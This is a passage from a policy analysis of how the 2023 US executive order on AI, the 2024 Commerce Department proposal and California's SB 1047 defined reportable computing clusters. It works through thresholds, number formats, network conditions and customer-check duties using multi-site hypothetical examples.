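*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* interprets the hardware reporting duty as aimed at clusters that could carry out training runs above the order's model threshold of 10^26 operations. The speed threshold is consistent with this, since a cluster that just meets it needs about a month for such a run. It was presumably meant to exclude smaller clusters, which would need several months or a year. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers the threshold high but still useful for identifying the companies that matter in governing the most advanced models.

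Because the order counts the "theoretical maximum", an owner can add up the speeds on the chips' data sheets. But those speeds depend on the number format, which the order does not specify. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, pointed this out in the week of the signing and judged 16-bit numbers most likely, because AI companies usually state performance in that format.

The wording could also support a stricter reading. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest speed a chip can reach, and "for training AI" limits this to number formats that developers can train with. On NVIDIA's H100, the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, this would mean 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The word "integer" makes no difference, because the H100 handles 8-bit integers at the same speed as 8-bit floating-point numbers.

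Sparsity can double the figure again. If half the numbers in a calculation are zero and the zeros follow a fixed pattern, the chip can skip them. NVIDIA's data sheet lists speeds with sparsity, although developers seldom train large models that way. Speeds without it are called dense.

The H100 performs 0.989 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second, so reaching the threshold takes 10^20 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15), or about 101,000 chips. The table gives the same calculation for the other formats and for NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin GPU, using NVIDIA's dense speeds for Rubin.

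| Number format | H100s needed for 10^20 OP/s | Rubin GPUs needed for 10^20 OP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 50,500 | |
| 8-bit, dense | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | |
| 4-bit, dense | not available | 2,900 |

The number of H100 chips needed to reach the threshold varies by a factor of four, and would vary by a factor of eight if an owner counted a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Chip makers count it as two, and the Commerce Department later proposed doing the same and leaving sparsity out of the calculation.

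The choice of number format affected how the largest clusters of the time compared with the threshold. According to Epoch AI, 1,000 H100s amounted to 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024, which puts that cluster at about 100,000 H100s. Its peak speed was 0.99 × 10^20 OP/s in dense 16-bit numbers, practically at the threshold, and almost twice the threshold in 8-bit numbers. So on the reading that Data Center Dynamics thought most likely, the world's most powerful AI cluster only just reached the threshold in the last weeks of the order.

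In September 2024, more than seven months after sending out its survey, the US Department of Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

### Faster chips and smaller sites

Clusters soon outgrew the threshold. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the computing performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. In March 2025, two months after the order ended, the leading system was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of power. If each chip was as fast as an H100, the system's peak speed was about 2 × 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit numbers, twice the threshold.

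Part of this growth comes from buying more chips and part from each chip getting faster. Faster chips let a smaller site reach 10^20 OP/s. Reaching it in 16-bit numbers takes a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as H100s. The power needed also falls, but by less. Colossus needed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a site of 50,500 H100s, enough for the threshold in 8-bit numbers, would draw about 76 megawatts. In the 10-gigawatt network that Epoch AI designed in 2025, the same speed takes 50 megawatts.

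Faster chips narrow the gap that the co-location condition leaves. Three distant sites that are each below the threshold have a combined speed of less than 3 × 10^20 OP/s. At 16-bit precision, that is about 303,000 H100s but only 75,000 Rubin GPUs. Replacing the H100s at such sites with the same number of Rubin GPUs would quadruple each site's speed, so any site that had been above a quarter of the threshold would become reportable.

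Small sites would take much longer to reach 10^20 OP/s. A site at 2 × 10^18 OP/s, like those in the sixty-site example, would have to become fifty times faster, which would take a little over four years if it grew as quickly as the systems that Pilz and colleagues studied. That assumes the owner keeps adding chips as well as replacing them, which small sites may not have the space or power to do.

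The gap also narrows only if the threshold stays fixed. It would then cover more and more clusters, including many too small to train a leading model, and a regulator would eventually want to raise it. The order required Commerce to update its conditions for this sort of reason. If Commerce had doubled the threshold every nine months to keep pace with the largest systems, the reporting burden would have stayed small, but sites below the threshold could have grown just as fast without being reportable.

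### The two examples

Neither the three-campus example nor the sixty-site example contains a reportable cluster. The table adds a case in which each of the three campuses is twice as fast, at 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s. All speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

| | Three-campus example | Sixty-site example | Three larger campuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per site | 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s | 0.02 × 10^20 OP/s | 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s |
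| Combined peak speed | 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s | 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s | 3.6 × 10^20 OP/s |
| Clusters to report | none | none | three |
| Report on a model above 10^26 operations | yes | yes | yes |

In the three-campus example, the hardware falls outside the test only because it is spread over three data centres, each with 60% of the required speed. The combined speed is high enough, and the fibre between the campuses is probably fast enough too. The sixty sites each have 2% of the required speed, and they also fail the network condition because they use internet links well below 100 Gbit/s.

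Whether the owner would have to report the three campuses depends on the number format, which the order does not specify. With 15,000 Rubin GPUs, each campus has a peak speed of 2.6 × 10^20 OP/s in 8-bit numbers, so the owner would have to report all three. On this hardware, the choice of format matters as much as the distance between the campuses. The format makes no difference for the sixty sites, since each would still have only about 9% of the threshold speed.

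The owner of the three larger campuses has to report each one as a separate cluster. Commerce would learn each campus's location and speed, but not necessarily that fibre connects them or that they can train one model together. At 40% utilisation, one campus could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and all three together could perform 1.2 × 10^27. An official who looked only at individual entries would underestimate the largest possible run by a factor of three. The official could correct this by adding up entries with the same owner, but would have to find out whether the network between the sites is good enough for a joint run.

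The combined speed of several sites is harder to reconstruct from the reports when only some of them exceed the threshold. If one campus has 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s and two others have 0.6 × 10^20 each, the owner reports only the large one, and the government's list omits half of the combined speed.

### The threshold for models

The order's duty to report models would still have applied in all three cases. The provisional condition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the machines were. Both examples exceed that number within a month, so a company developing a dual-use foundation model on either would have had to report it. The report also had to cover planned training and the physical protection of the training process, which could have revealed the sites that the hardware duty did not cover.

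This duty is easy to apply to the sixty sites if one company directs the run. How it applies is less clear if the sites belong to many people who cooperate without a formal organisation, because the duty on models applied to "companies" and the order did not define the word.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* noted in early 2024 that one existing model appeared to exceed it, while no publicly known model had reached 10^26. The order did not set a lower cluster threshold for such models. A single site of the sixty, at 2 × 10^18 OP/s and 40% utilisation, would reach 10^23 operations in about 35 hours, although its speed is only a fiftieth of the cluster threshold. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet on ordinary text, using 4.8 × 10^23 operations.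 A biological model trained the same way with as much computing would have exceeded the 10^23 threshold.

The order combined the two tests for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Section 4.2(c), which rested on the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Until Commerce set other criteria, a model counted as large only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the customer used a cluster that met the three conditions, including being in a single data centre.

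If a foreign company rented the three campuses for a run of 10^26 operations, the provider would therefore not have had to report it under these conditions. A US company that trained the same model on the same machines would have had to report it as the developer. Whether the government learned of a foreign training run could thus depend on where the hardware was. The drafters may have added the cluster test because a provider can easily tell which of its clusters a customer is using, but this is a guess.

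### The revocation

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which lists 78 revocations (Federal Register, 2025). He confirmed this in a letter to Congress that March, which the government printed as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

*Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed three days later and which deals only with AI, already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Many accounts still credit Order 14179 with the revocation, including Ansari and the OECD (2026) database of national AI policies, which also dates it to 20 January. The confusion probably comes from the order's opening section, which includes the words "this order revokes certain existing AI policies".

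The difference affects what happened to measures that agencies had already taken. Order 14179 instructed officials to review actions taken under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, or to propose doing so. The OECD's entry describes it more broadly, as immediately revoking all those actions. Neither of Trump's orders changed the Defense Production Act or revoked the older delegation of the act's survey powers to Commerce. On Commerce's reading of the act, the department could survey large clusters again without new legislation, and could define a cluster differently.

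## The 2024 Commerce Department proposal: co-location removed, 300 Gbit/s required

On 11 September 2024, while the order was still in force, the Commerce Department published a proposed rule in the Federal Register that would have replaced the order's provisional conditions with a permanent regulation and quarterly reports. The proposed definition of a cluster dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

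Commerce presented the rule as a survey of the industries that supply national defence. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the government needed to encourage more development. Its mandatory survey of 26 January 2024 had gone to companies it had identified as model developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the new rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls that survey a pilot and explicitly extends the reporting duty to leading cloud providers.

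### The changes word by word

The proposal contains two slightly different versions of the cluster test, one in the preamble (the explanation before the legal text) and one in the regulation itself.

| | Executive order | Preamble of the proposal | Proposed regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster | the same | those "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one |
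| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | no condition | no condition |
| Network | "data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | "networking of over 300 Gbit/s" | "data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" |
| Peak speed | 10^20 OP/s | more than 10^20 OP/s | more than 10^20 OP/s |
| Sparsity | not mentioned | excluded | excluded |
| A multiplication followed by an addition | not mentioned | not mentioned | two operations |

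Commerce gave no reason for removing the location condition. It may have wanted to cover training across several buildings or campuses, which Google had already done.

Network equipment comes in standard speeds, so "greater than 300" in practice means 400 Gbit/s or faster, which large AI clusters already had. The higher figure would therefore have excluded mainly older clusters and general-purpose data centres. It would still have been unclear whether the figure applies to one link or to several combined, and whether the two directions of a link are added together. If they are, a 200 Gbit/s link counts as 400 and meets the requirement.

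The proposed counting rules would have stopped owners from doubling a chip's stated peak speed by assuming sparsity, or halving it by counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation. But Commerce still did not specify a number format, and the choice of format makes a larger difference on current chips.

The proposal also changed "possess" a cluster to "coming into possession" of one, which happens only once. Read literally, the regulation would not have required a report from a cloud company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect, and the January survey may have missed that company too. The preamble suggests the company would have had to report, since it requires reports from companies that "have developed" large clusters.

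Two trade associations noticed that the reporting duty was unclear for clusters in continuous operation. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked whether owners of such clusters would have to keep reporting. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) suggested that, after a first full report, owners should only have to confirm that a cluster was still running. The Commerce Department had already promised a similar "simple notification" in the preamble for cases where nothing had changed, but did not include it in the regulation's text.

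### "Networking" and "data center networking"

Whether the owner in the three-campus example had to report would have depended on the words "data center". Private fibre connects the campuses, which have a combined peak speed of 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s. Meta's fibre between regions ends in 800 Gbit/s ports, well above the required 300 Gbit/s. If any "networking" counted, the three campuses would have formed one cluster and the owner would have had to report it.

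If only "data center networking" counts, the owner could argue that the phrase means the network inside a data centre. Fibre between distant campuses would then not count, and the campuses would be separate clusters, each below the threshold. Commerce could reply that the phrase describes a type of equipment, wherever the cables run.

The history of the text supports the wider reading, in which a cluster can span several sites. The order had required both data-centre networking and a single data centre. If the networking condition already confined a cluster to one site, removing the single-data-centre condition would have changed nothing, and agencies don't usually delete a condition without meaning to change the rule. The purpose of the rule also supports this reading, because Commerce wanted to know which companies had enough hardware to train a powerful model, and a company can train one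 across three connected campuses.

On the other hand, the text of the regulation would have read "data center networking", and a preamble cannot override that text. Breaking the rule could also have been a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal provision in favour of the accused, which would have helped an owner who had relied on the narrow reading.

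The table compares the results, using 16-bit speeds.

| | Executive order | "Networking" | "Data center networking", read narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campuses of 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s | none | one cluster of 1.8 × 10^20 | none |
| Three campuses of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s | three clusters | one cluster of 3.6 × 10^20 | three clusters |
| One campus of 1.2 × 10^20 and two of 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s | one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 | one cluster of 2.4 × 10^20 | one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 |
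| Sixty sites of 0.02 × 10^20 OP/s | none | none | none |

The sixty-site example falls outside both versions. Its combined speed of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s is high enough, but its internet lines carry about 10 Gbit/s, a thirtieth of the proposed 300 Gbit/s. Low-communication training needs only a few Gbit/s between sites, so raising the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s moved it further from what such training uses.

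The test depends on how fast the links are, regardless of how much of that speed a training run uses. Google's low-communication run across four regions needed only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, but if links faster than 300 Gbit/s connected those regions, the run took place within a single cluster under the "networking" version. Sixty sites using the same method over ordinary internet lines would not form a single cluster.

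Without the order's location condition, a cloud company's whole fleet could count as one cluster, although much of it serves customers and isn't available for a joint training run. The total would then overstate the largest possible run, while separate entries for each site would understate it. To interpret the total, officials would need to know where the machines are, how they are connected and what they are used for.

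Law firms summarised the test differently. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* uses the preamble's wording, while Mayer Brown's summary and Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* use the regulation's. Mayer Brown describes the threshold as higher than the order's because it requires a faster network. The network threshold is higher, but the definition as a whole could cover more hardware because it has no location condition.

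### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A US company would therefore have had to report a cluster it built abroad. Winston & Strawn point out that the proposal did not mention subsidiaries. The duty might not have applied to a foreign cluster owned by a subsidiary formed under foreign law.

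Reporting would have had several stages:

1. Every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, the company emails Commerce a notice of its "applicable activities". These are training runs above 10^26 operations and the acquisition or development of large clusters. The notice also covers plans for the next six months.
2. Commerce sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer.
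3. If an answer is incomplete, the company must resubmit it within 14 days. It has 7 days to answer requests for clarification, unless Commerce grants an extension.
4. Once the company has no more activities to report, it confirms this in each of the next seven quarters. After that it can stop until it has something new to report.

Companies that had answered the January 2024 survey would have had to report only what had changed since. If the rule had been in force in 2025, a company planning to start building a cluster that September would have had to report the plan to Commerce in its notice of 15 April, before construction began, because that notice covered everything up to 15 October.

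The seven confirmations fit a training run better than a cluster, because a run ends while a cluster may operate for years. Under the regulation's wording, a company that finished building a cluster and started nothing else could stop reporting to Commerce after seven quarters, even if the cluster was still running. Under the preamble, however, companies would report for as long as they meet the requirements, and a company that owns a large cluster would still meet them if possession counts.

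A short, unplanned run could also finish before Commerce heard of it. The three campuses need only 16 days for 10^26 operations, but if their owner decided on such a run just after one notice, the next would come almost three months later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, therefore wanted companies to report unexpected runs promptly, for example within one business week. It added that this would discourage companies from starting risky runs right after a report.

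Industry groups wanted to report less often than quarterly. CCIA and SIIA proposed one or two reports a year, and CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said quarterly reporting was not sufficiently justified and recommended annual reports.

Commerce had estimated the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. With 15 companies, the most it expected, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 per quarter. CCIA and SIIA, citing industry experience, both called the hours estimate far too low, but neither gave its own figure.

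Even several times 333 hours would be a small expense for an owner of such hardware. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt network implies a price of about $40,000 per GPU, so the 25,000 Rubin GPUs needed to reach the threshold in 16-bit numbers would cost about $1 billion. The maximum fine is $10,000, about a quarter of the price of one GPU.

The six-month look-ahead period is a stronger reason against annual reports. If companies report once a year but cover only the next six months, they never give advance notice of their plans for the other six. Two reports a year would be just enough to close this gap, and MIRI considered anything less frequent insufficient. A compromise of six-monthly reports, with prompt notice of unexpected training runs, would have met much of what both sides wanted.

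### What the comments said about clusters

Commerce had specifically asked for comments on the thresholds. MIRI, CCIA, SIIA, Mozilla (2024), the Center for Data Innovation (2024) and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, all submitted comments, but none discussed the 300 Gbit/s figure or the removal of the location condition.

Some commenters may not have noticed the changes. In the preamble, Commerce first says it "has included the technical conditions" of the executive order, then introduces the new test as an additional set of parameters for comment. Only the regulation's text at the end shows that the new test had replaced the old one. CCIA describes the thresholds as based on the order's conditions. The Future of Life Institute went further and recommended the order's definition, including a single data centre and 100 Gbit/s, for a national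 registry of large collections of chips. Its submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), gives no reason for keeping the location condition, which would have excluded the three campuses from the registry.

In a footnote, however, Chaudhry doubts that the speed threshold is low enough. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 OP/s would take about 11 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. Chaudhry suggests that 10^19 OP/s may be more appropriate, because a cluster of roughly that speed could perform 10^26 operations within a quarter.

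This change would have covered the three campuses without any dispute over networking, since each has six times the computing speed of the lower threshold. The sixty sites would still have fallen outside it because each has only a fifth of the required computing speed. The drawback would have been more reports, since about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips reach 10^19 OP/s using 16-bit numbers, and the leading cluster at the end of 2024 had ten times that many chips.

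Progress in training methods is another reason to lower the threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. A cluster of 10^19 OP/s could train it in 36 days at 40% utilisation, and one of the sixty sites could train it alone in about six months.

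Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked Commerce to review the thresholds at least every six months, but for the opposite purpose. It feared that outdated thresholds would cover smaller developers who were no longer near the frontier. Both concerns are reasonable, because a low threshold follows what a given amount of computing can produce, while a rising one limits the list to the largest companies.

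The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to all computing thresholds. It argued that they are a poor measure of risk, since a model trained with less computing may be more capable than one trained with more, and proposed performance thresholds instead. MIRI agreed that computing is an imperfect measure but considered it the best available. The objection is stronger against the duty to report models than against the duty to report clusters. A rule meant to identify a cluster before it trains a model has to use some property of the hardware, because there is no model to test yet.

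MIRI also found that the regulation's four topics for follow-up questions did not include clusters, although the order had required reports on their location and total computing power. The topics were training activities, possession of the finished models, safety tests, and other safety or security matters. Commerce could have asked about clusters anyway, because its list was not exhaustive. MIRI proposed a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. It wanted each report to include the number and type of chips, how they were connected, and what share of the cluster's use went to training. With these details, an official could have judged whether the three campuses could train one model together, even if the owner had listed them separately.

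MIRI also suggested that cloud companies provide information even on customers whose use stays below the reporting threshold, in case a customer was splitting up a large project. This comes closer to covering the sixty-site example, and could help if the sites belonged to a provider that already had to report another cluster. A provider with only small sites would still have had no duty to report, and several providers might each see only part of the project.

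Mozilla asked what an American programmer would have to do after contributing in their free time to an open-source model that later passed the threshold. Such a person may not know who started the project or what its plans are. The Center for Data Innovation doubted that anyone clearly "owns" or "possesses" some collaborative models. Unlike the order, the proposal defined "company", and its definition included "any other organized group of persons", so an organised group running the sixty sites would have counted as a company. But the definition did not specify which member should report, and it is doubtful that a loose collection of volunteers would have been an organised group.

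The trade associations CCIA and SIIA also objected, on security grounds, to sending sensitive information by email. CCIA wanted the rule to exempt the reports explicitly from public-records requests, and SIIA asked Commerce to clarify whether they would be exempt. MIRI supported strict protection but warned against using secrecy as a reason to collect too little. A list of the largest US clusters and their locations would be valuable to an attacker, so the objection to email seems justified whatever the rule's merits.

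### What became of the proposal

The comment period ended on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed, based on a copy from 15 November. Commerce had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the executive order two months later, so companies never had to send the quarterly notices. The January 2024 survey appears to be the only time the federal government made AI companies report under the order's hardware provisions.

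The revocation removed the instruction to write the proposal but did not by itself withdraw the proposal. Commerce could still start again under the Defense Production Act, though it would now have to justify the reports without an order requiring them.

The Center for AI Policy supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. A statute would have outlasted the order and largely settled the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act allows such reports. Congress does not appear to have passed one, and as of October 2026, no general federal duty to report computing clusters seems to be in force.

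Pending legislation is harder to be sure about, because a reporting duty can be one clause in a much larger bill. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported chips, but it would not give Commerce a list of the clusters in the United States.

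## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed it

On 7 February 2024, seven months before the Commerce Department published its proposal, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess them for catastrophic risks, and companies operating large computing clusters to check some of their customers. Both houses passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

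### A cluster without a location condition

The final bill defines a computing cluster as a group of machines "transitively connected" by "data center networking" faster than 100 Gbit/s. The machines must be usable for training AI and have a combined theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The bill uses the same two numbers as the 2023 executive order but omits the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

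The definition stayed the same from March 2024 until the final vote. The March wording appears in a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the June wording in a similar analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate analysis gives no reason for the bill's omission of the location condition. The drafters may have wanted to cover connected sites, or they may have relied on one of the summaries of the order that mention only speed and bandwidth.

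As in the Commerce proposal, it is unclear whether "data center networking" includes private fibre between distant campuses. The drafting history is weaker evidence here, because Commerce removed a condition from an existing federal rule, whereas California's legislators were writing a new law. The case for including the fibre is otherwise stronger, because the Legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Operators who broke it would also have faced civil penalties rather than prison, so a court would have had less reason to resolve doubts in their favour.

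A small difference in wording could also have lowered the number of chips needed to meet the bill's definition of a cluster. The order counted a cluster's capacity "for training AI", whereas the bill counted the maximum capacity of any cluster that "can be used" for training. Read literally, the bill would have required operators to calculate capacity using the chips' fastest number format, even if developers used that format only to run finished models. The bill did not specify a format or say whether to count the speedup from sparsity.

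### What the operator had to do

SB 1047 did not require operators to report their clusters to the state. It required them to have written policies for dealing with large customers, covering six tasks:

1. Identify the customer. The operator records who the customer is, how it pays, how to contact it and what business purpose it has for using the cluster.
2. Assess whether the customer intends to train a "covered model", the bill's term for a model above certain computing and cost thresholds.
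3. Repeat the checks before each further use that is large enough to train such a model.
4. Keep the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the machines, with the date and time of each access.
5. Keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.
6. Be able to promptly shut down any machines on which the customer trains or runs models.

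Fines for operators could reach $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The Commerce proposal's maximum was $10,000.

The March version required operators to assess once a year whether a customer intended to deploy a covered model. The June version changed "deploy" to "train". Under the earlier wording, an operator might have learned nothing about a customer that planned to train a model and keep it for internal use. Both versions also required operators to publish uniform prices, to protect start-ups from discrimination, but the final bill dropped this requirement.

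The bill would not have required an operator to turn away a customer that planned to train a covered model, or to tell anyone about it. The operator's records would have been useful mainly for checking on developers, who would have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement once their models were in use. If a developer sent none, the records could have shown that the developer had rented enough hardware for a covered model. But the Attorney General would have needed to know which operator to ask, and the bill created no list of clusters.

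The shutdown duty is also less effective for a run spread over several operators, because each can switch off only its own machines. If one operator did so, the remaining sites would stall under ordinary data parallelism until the developer restarted the run without the missing machines, but they could keep training under Decoupled DiLoCo. The bill partly made up for this by requiring the developer to be able to stop the whole run.

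### When the checks applied

An operator had duties only if its cluster met the definition and a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model". The Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that smaller customers would not trigger any of the checks.

Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. A model also qualified if a developer produced it by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune (further train) a covered model. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

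The checks would have applied regardless of how the customer used the machines. A company that rented enough hardware to train a covered model, but used it only to run a chatbot, would still have had to identify itself and explain its purpose.

The bill did not specify the period over which an operator should add up a customer's use. The table shows how long customers of different sizes would take to reach each computing threshold, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

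| Rubin GPUs rented | Time for 3 × 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 9 days | 29 days |
| 15,000 | 14 days | 48 days |
| 5,000 | 43 days | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 7 months | 2 years |

A customer with 25,000 GPUs clearly has enough computing power to train a covered model. A customer with 1,000 GPUs would also use enough in total, but only over two years, during which it might finish many unrelated jobs. Counting each contract or project separately would be sensible, but the bill left the operator to decide how to count.

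It is also unclear whether the threshold for the checks was 10^26 operations or 3 × 10^25. An operator would naturally use 10^26, but the bill's definition of a developer treats large-scale fine-tuning as a form of "initial training" of a covered model. On that reading, the lower figure could be enough to trigger the checks, at least for a customer with access to an existing covered model. The operator might not know whether the customer had such access until it asked.

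The cost condition depends on the price of renting chips. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours on single H100s, so the run costs more than $100 million if an H100 rents for more than $1.42 an hour. On Rubin GPUs, the same run takes only 17 million hours and costs more than $100 million only if a GPU rents for more than $5.76 an hour. Faster chips can therefore take a run out of the law without changing the number of operations. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, assumed in 2024 that models of this size would cost at least $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if runs of 10^26 operations became cheaper and proved dangerous.

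### The two examples

If the owner of the three campuses had trained its own model on them, it would have had no customer to check, but it would still have had a developer's duties. This was less certain in an earlier draft, which excluded "a computing cluster" from the definition of a developer. The Assembly committee asked whether OpenAI would escape the law by buying a cluster and using it only for its own training, and proposed a simpler definition that would prevent this.

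The table assumes instead that a single customer rents all the machines for long enough to train a covered model.

| | Clusters if fibre between sites counts | Clusters if it does not | Must the operator check the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campuses of 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s | one | none | only if the fibre counts |
| Three campuses of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s | one | three | yes |
| One campus of 1.2 × 10^20 and two of 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s | one | one | yes |
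| Sixty sites of 0.02 × 10^20 OP/s | none | none | no |

How long a run must last to reach the $100 million cost threshold depends on the rental price. At $3 per GPU-hour, an illustrative round figure, the three campuses with their 45,000 Rubin GPUs would reach it after 31 days, having performed 1.9 × 10^26 operations. A run that stopped after 16 days would have passed the computing threshold but cost only about half of the required $100 million.

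In the mixed case, the owner operates a qualifying cluster even if the fibre does not count, because one campus is large enough on its own. The customer's use of the two smaller campuses probably counts too, because the bill refers to a customer's "compute resources" without limiting them to machines in the qualifying cluster. An operator with several sites would therefore have had good reason to add up each customer's use across all of them.

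The sixty sites do not form a cluster, because they do not meet the speed and network thresholds, which are the same as in the executive order. None of their operators would have had to identify the customer, even if one company owned all sixty.

The developer's duties would still have applied to a covered model trained on the sixty sites. They could also have applied to a loose collaboration, since the bill's definition of a "person" includes any "group of persons acting in concert". That definition is clearer than the executive order's "companies", which the order doesn't define, but it would still have been hard to decide which member of the group had to write the safety plan or sign the yearly statement.

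### Customers with several providers

A developer may rent from several cloud companies because no single one has enough free capacity, or to avoid depending on one supplier. Each operator then sees only its own part of the work. The final bill did not require operators to ask customers what they rented elsewhere, to exchange figures with other operators or to send customer totals to the state.

The duty to repeat the checks does not fill this gap, because it applies to a customer who repeatedly uses enough computing to train a covered model, so each use must be large enough by itself. The assessment of the customer's intentions would not help either, because an operator has to make it only after the customer's use of that operator's computing is large enough.

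Operators would also have had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from federal standards bodies. That guidance could have recommended asking about other providers, but operators would not have been strictly bound to follow it. Under later proposals, providers would share customer totals.

Renting from several providers would not have changed the developer's obligations, because the computing and cost thresholds for a covered model applied to the whole run, wherever the machines were and whoever owned them. But if no operator had a reason to open a file on the customer, the state would have lost its independent evidence, and the Attorney General would have had to rely on the developer's own account or on employees, whom the bill protected if they reported violations.

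### Objections to the bill and to the customer checks

Most of the recorded criticism concerned developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists opponents including CCIA and SIIA, the trade associations that later criticised the Commerce proposal. It quotes no objection aimed specifically at the customer checks, though several of the general objections apply to those checks too.

One objection was that the bill was vague. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that supported the bill on condition of changes, called the bill's rules for developers "abstract and confusing" in *S.B. 1047* (2024). A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition of a covered model gave "little to no certainty" in practice. In March, that definition also included models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if they could be expected to perform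 as well as a model trained with more. An operator would have had to guess how much computing such a model required, and that amount would have fallen as training methods improved.

The Senate committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity, and Wiener promised to work on it. By June the $100 million condition had replaced the performance clause. This gave operators a figure they could calculate, although the bill still did not specify the period over which to count a customer's use.

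The coalition also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The Assembly committee responded by proposing that a state body update the computing thresholds starting in 2027. The committee considered both lowering and raising the threshold of 10^26 operations, since models below it might become dangerous and models above it might turn out to be harmless.

Senator Scott Wiener replied to concerns about the burden of compliance by saying that the bill affected only a "very small handful" of developers and that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties. His office had made the same point in its announcement of the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The argument also applies to operators, because few customers spend $100 million on a single project, and a cloud company already collects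 much of the required information for billing.

Assessing a customer's intentions is harder. The bill did not specify what evidence an operator needed or whether it could accept the customer's word. Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control both cloud computing and large models. A developer could therefore have had to reveal its training plans to a competitor, and the section on operators did not restrict what the competitor could do with them.

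The checks would also have raised privacy concerns, because operators would have kept payment details and a log of every access. The final bill let them limit the personal information they collected, for example by asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. Customers of this size are nearly always organisations, so the concern is smaller than it would be for a rule covering ordinary cloud accounts. Still, the access logs could have shown when and where individual employees worked.

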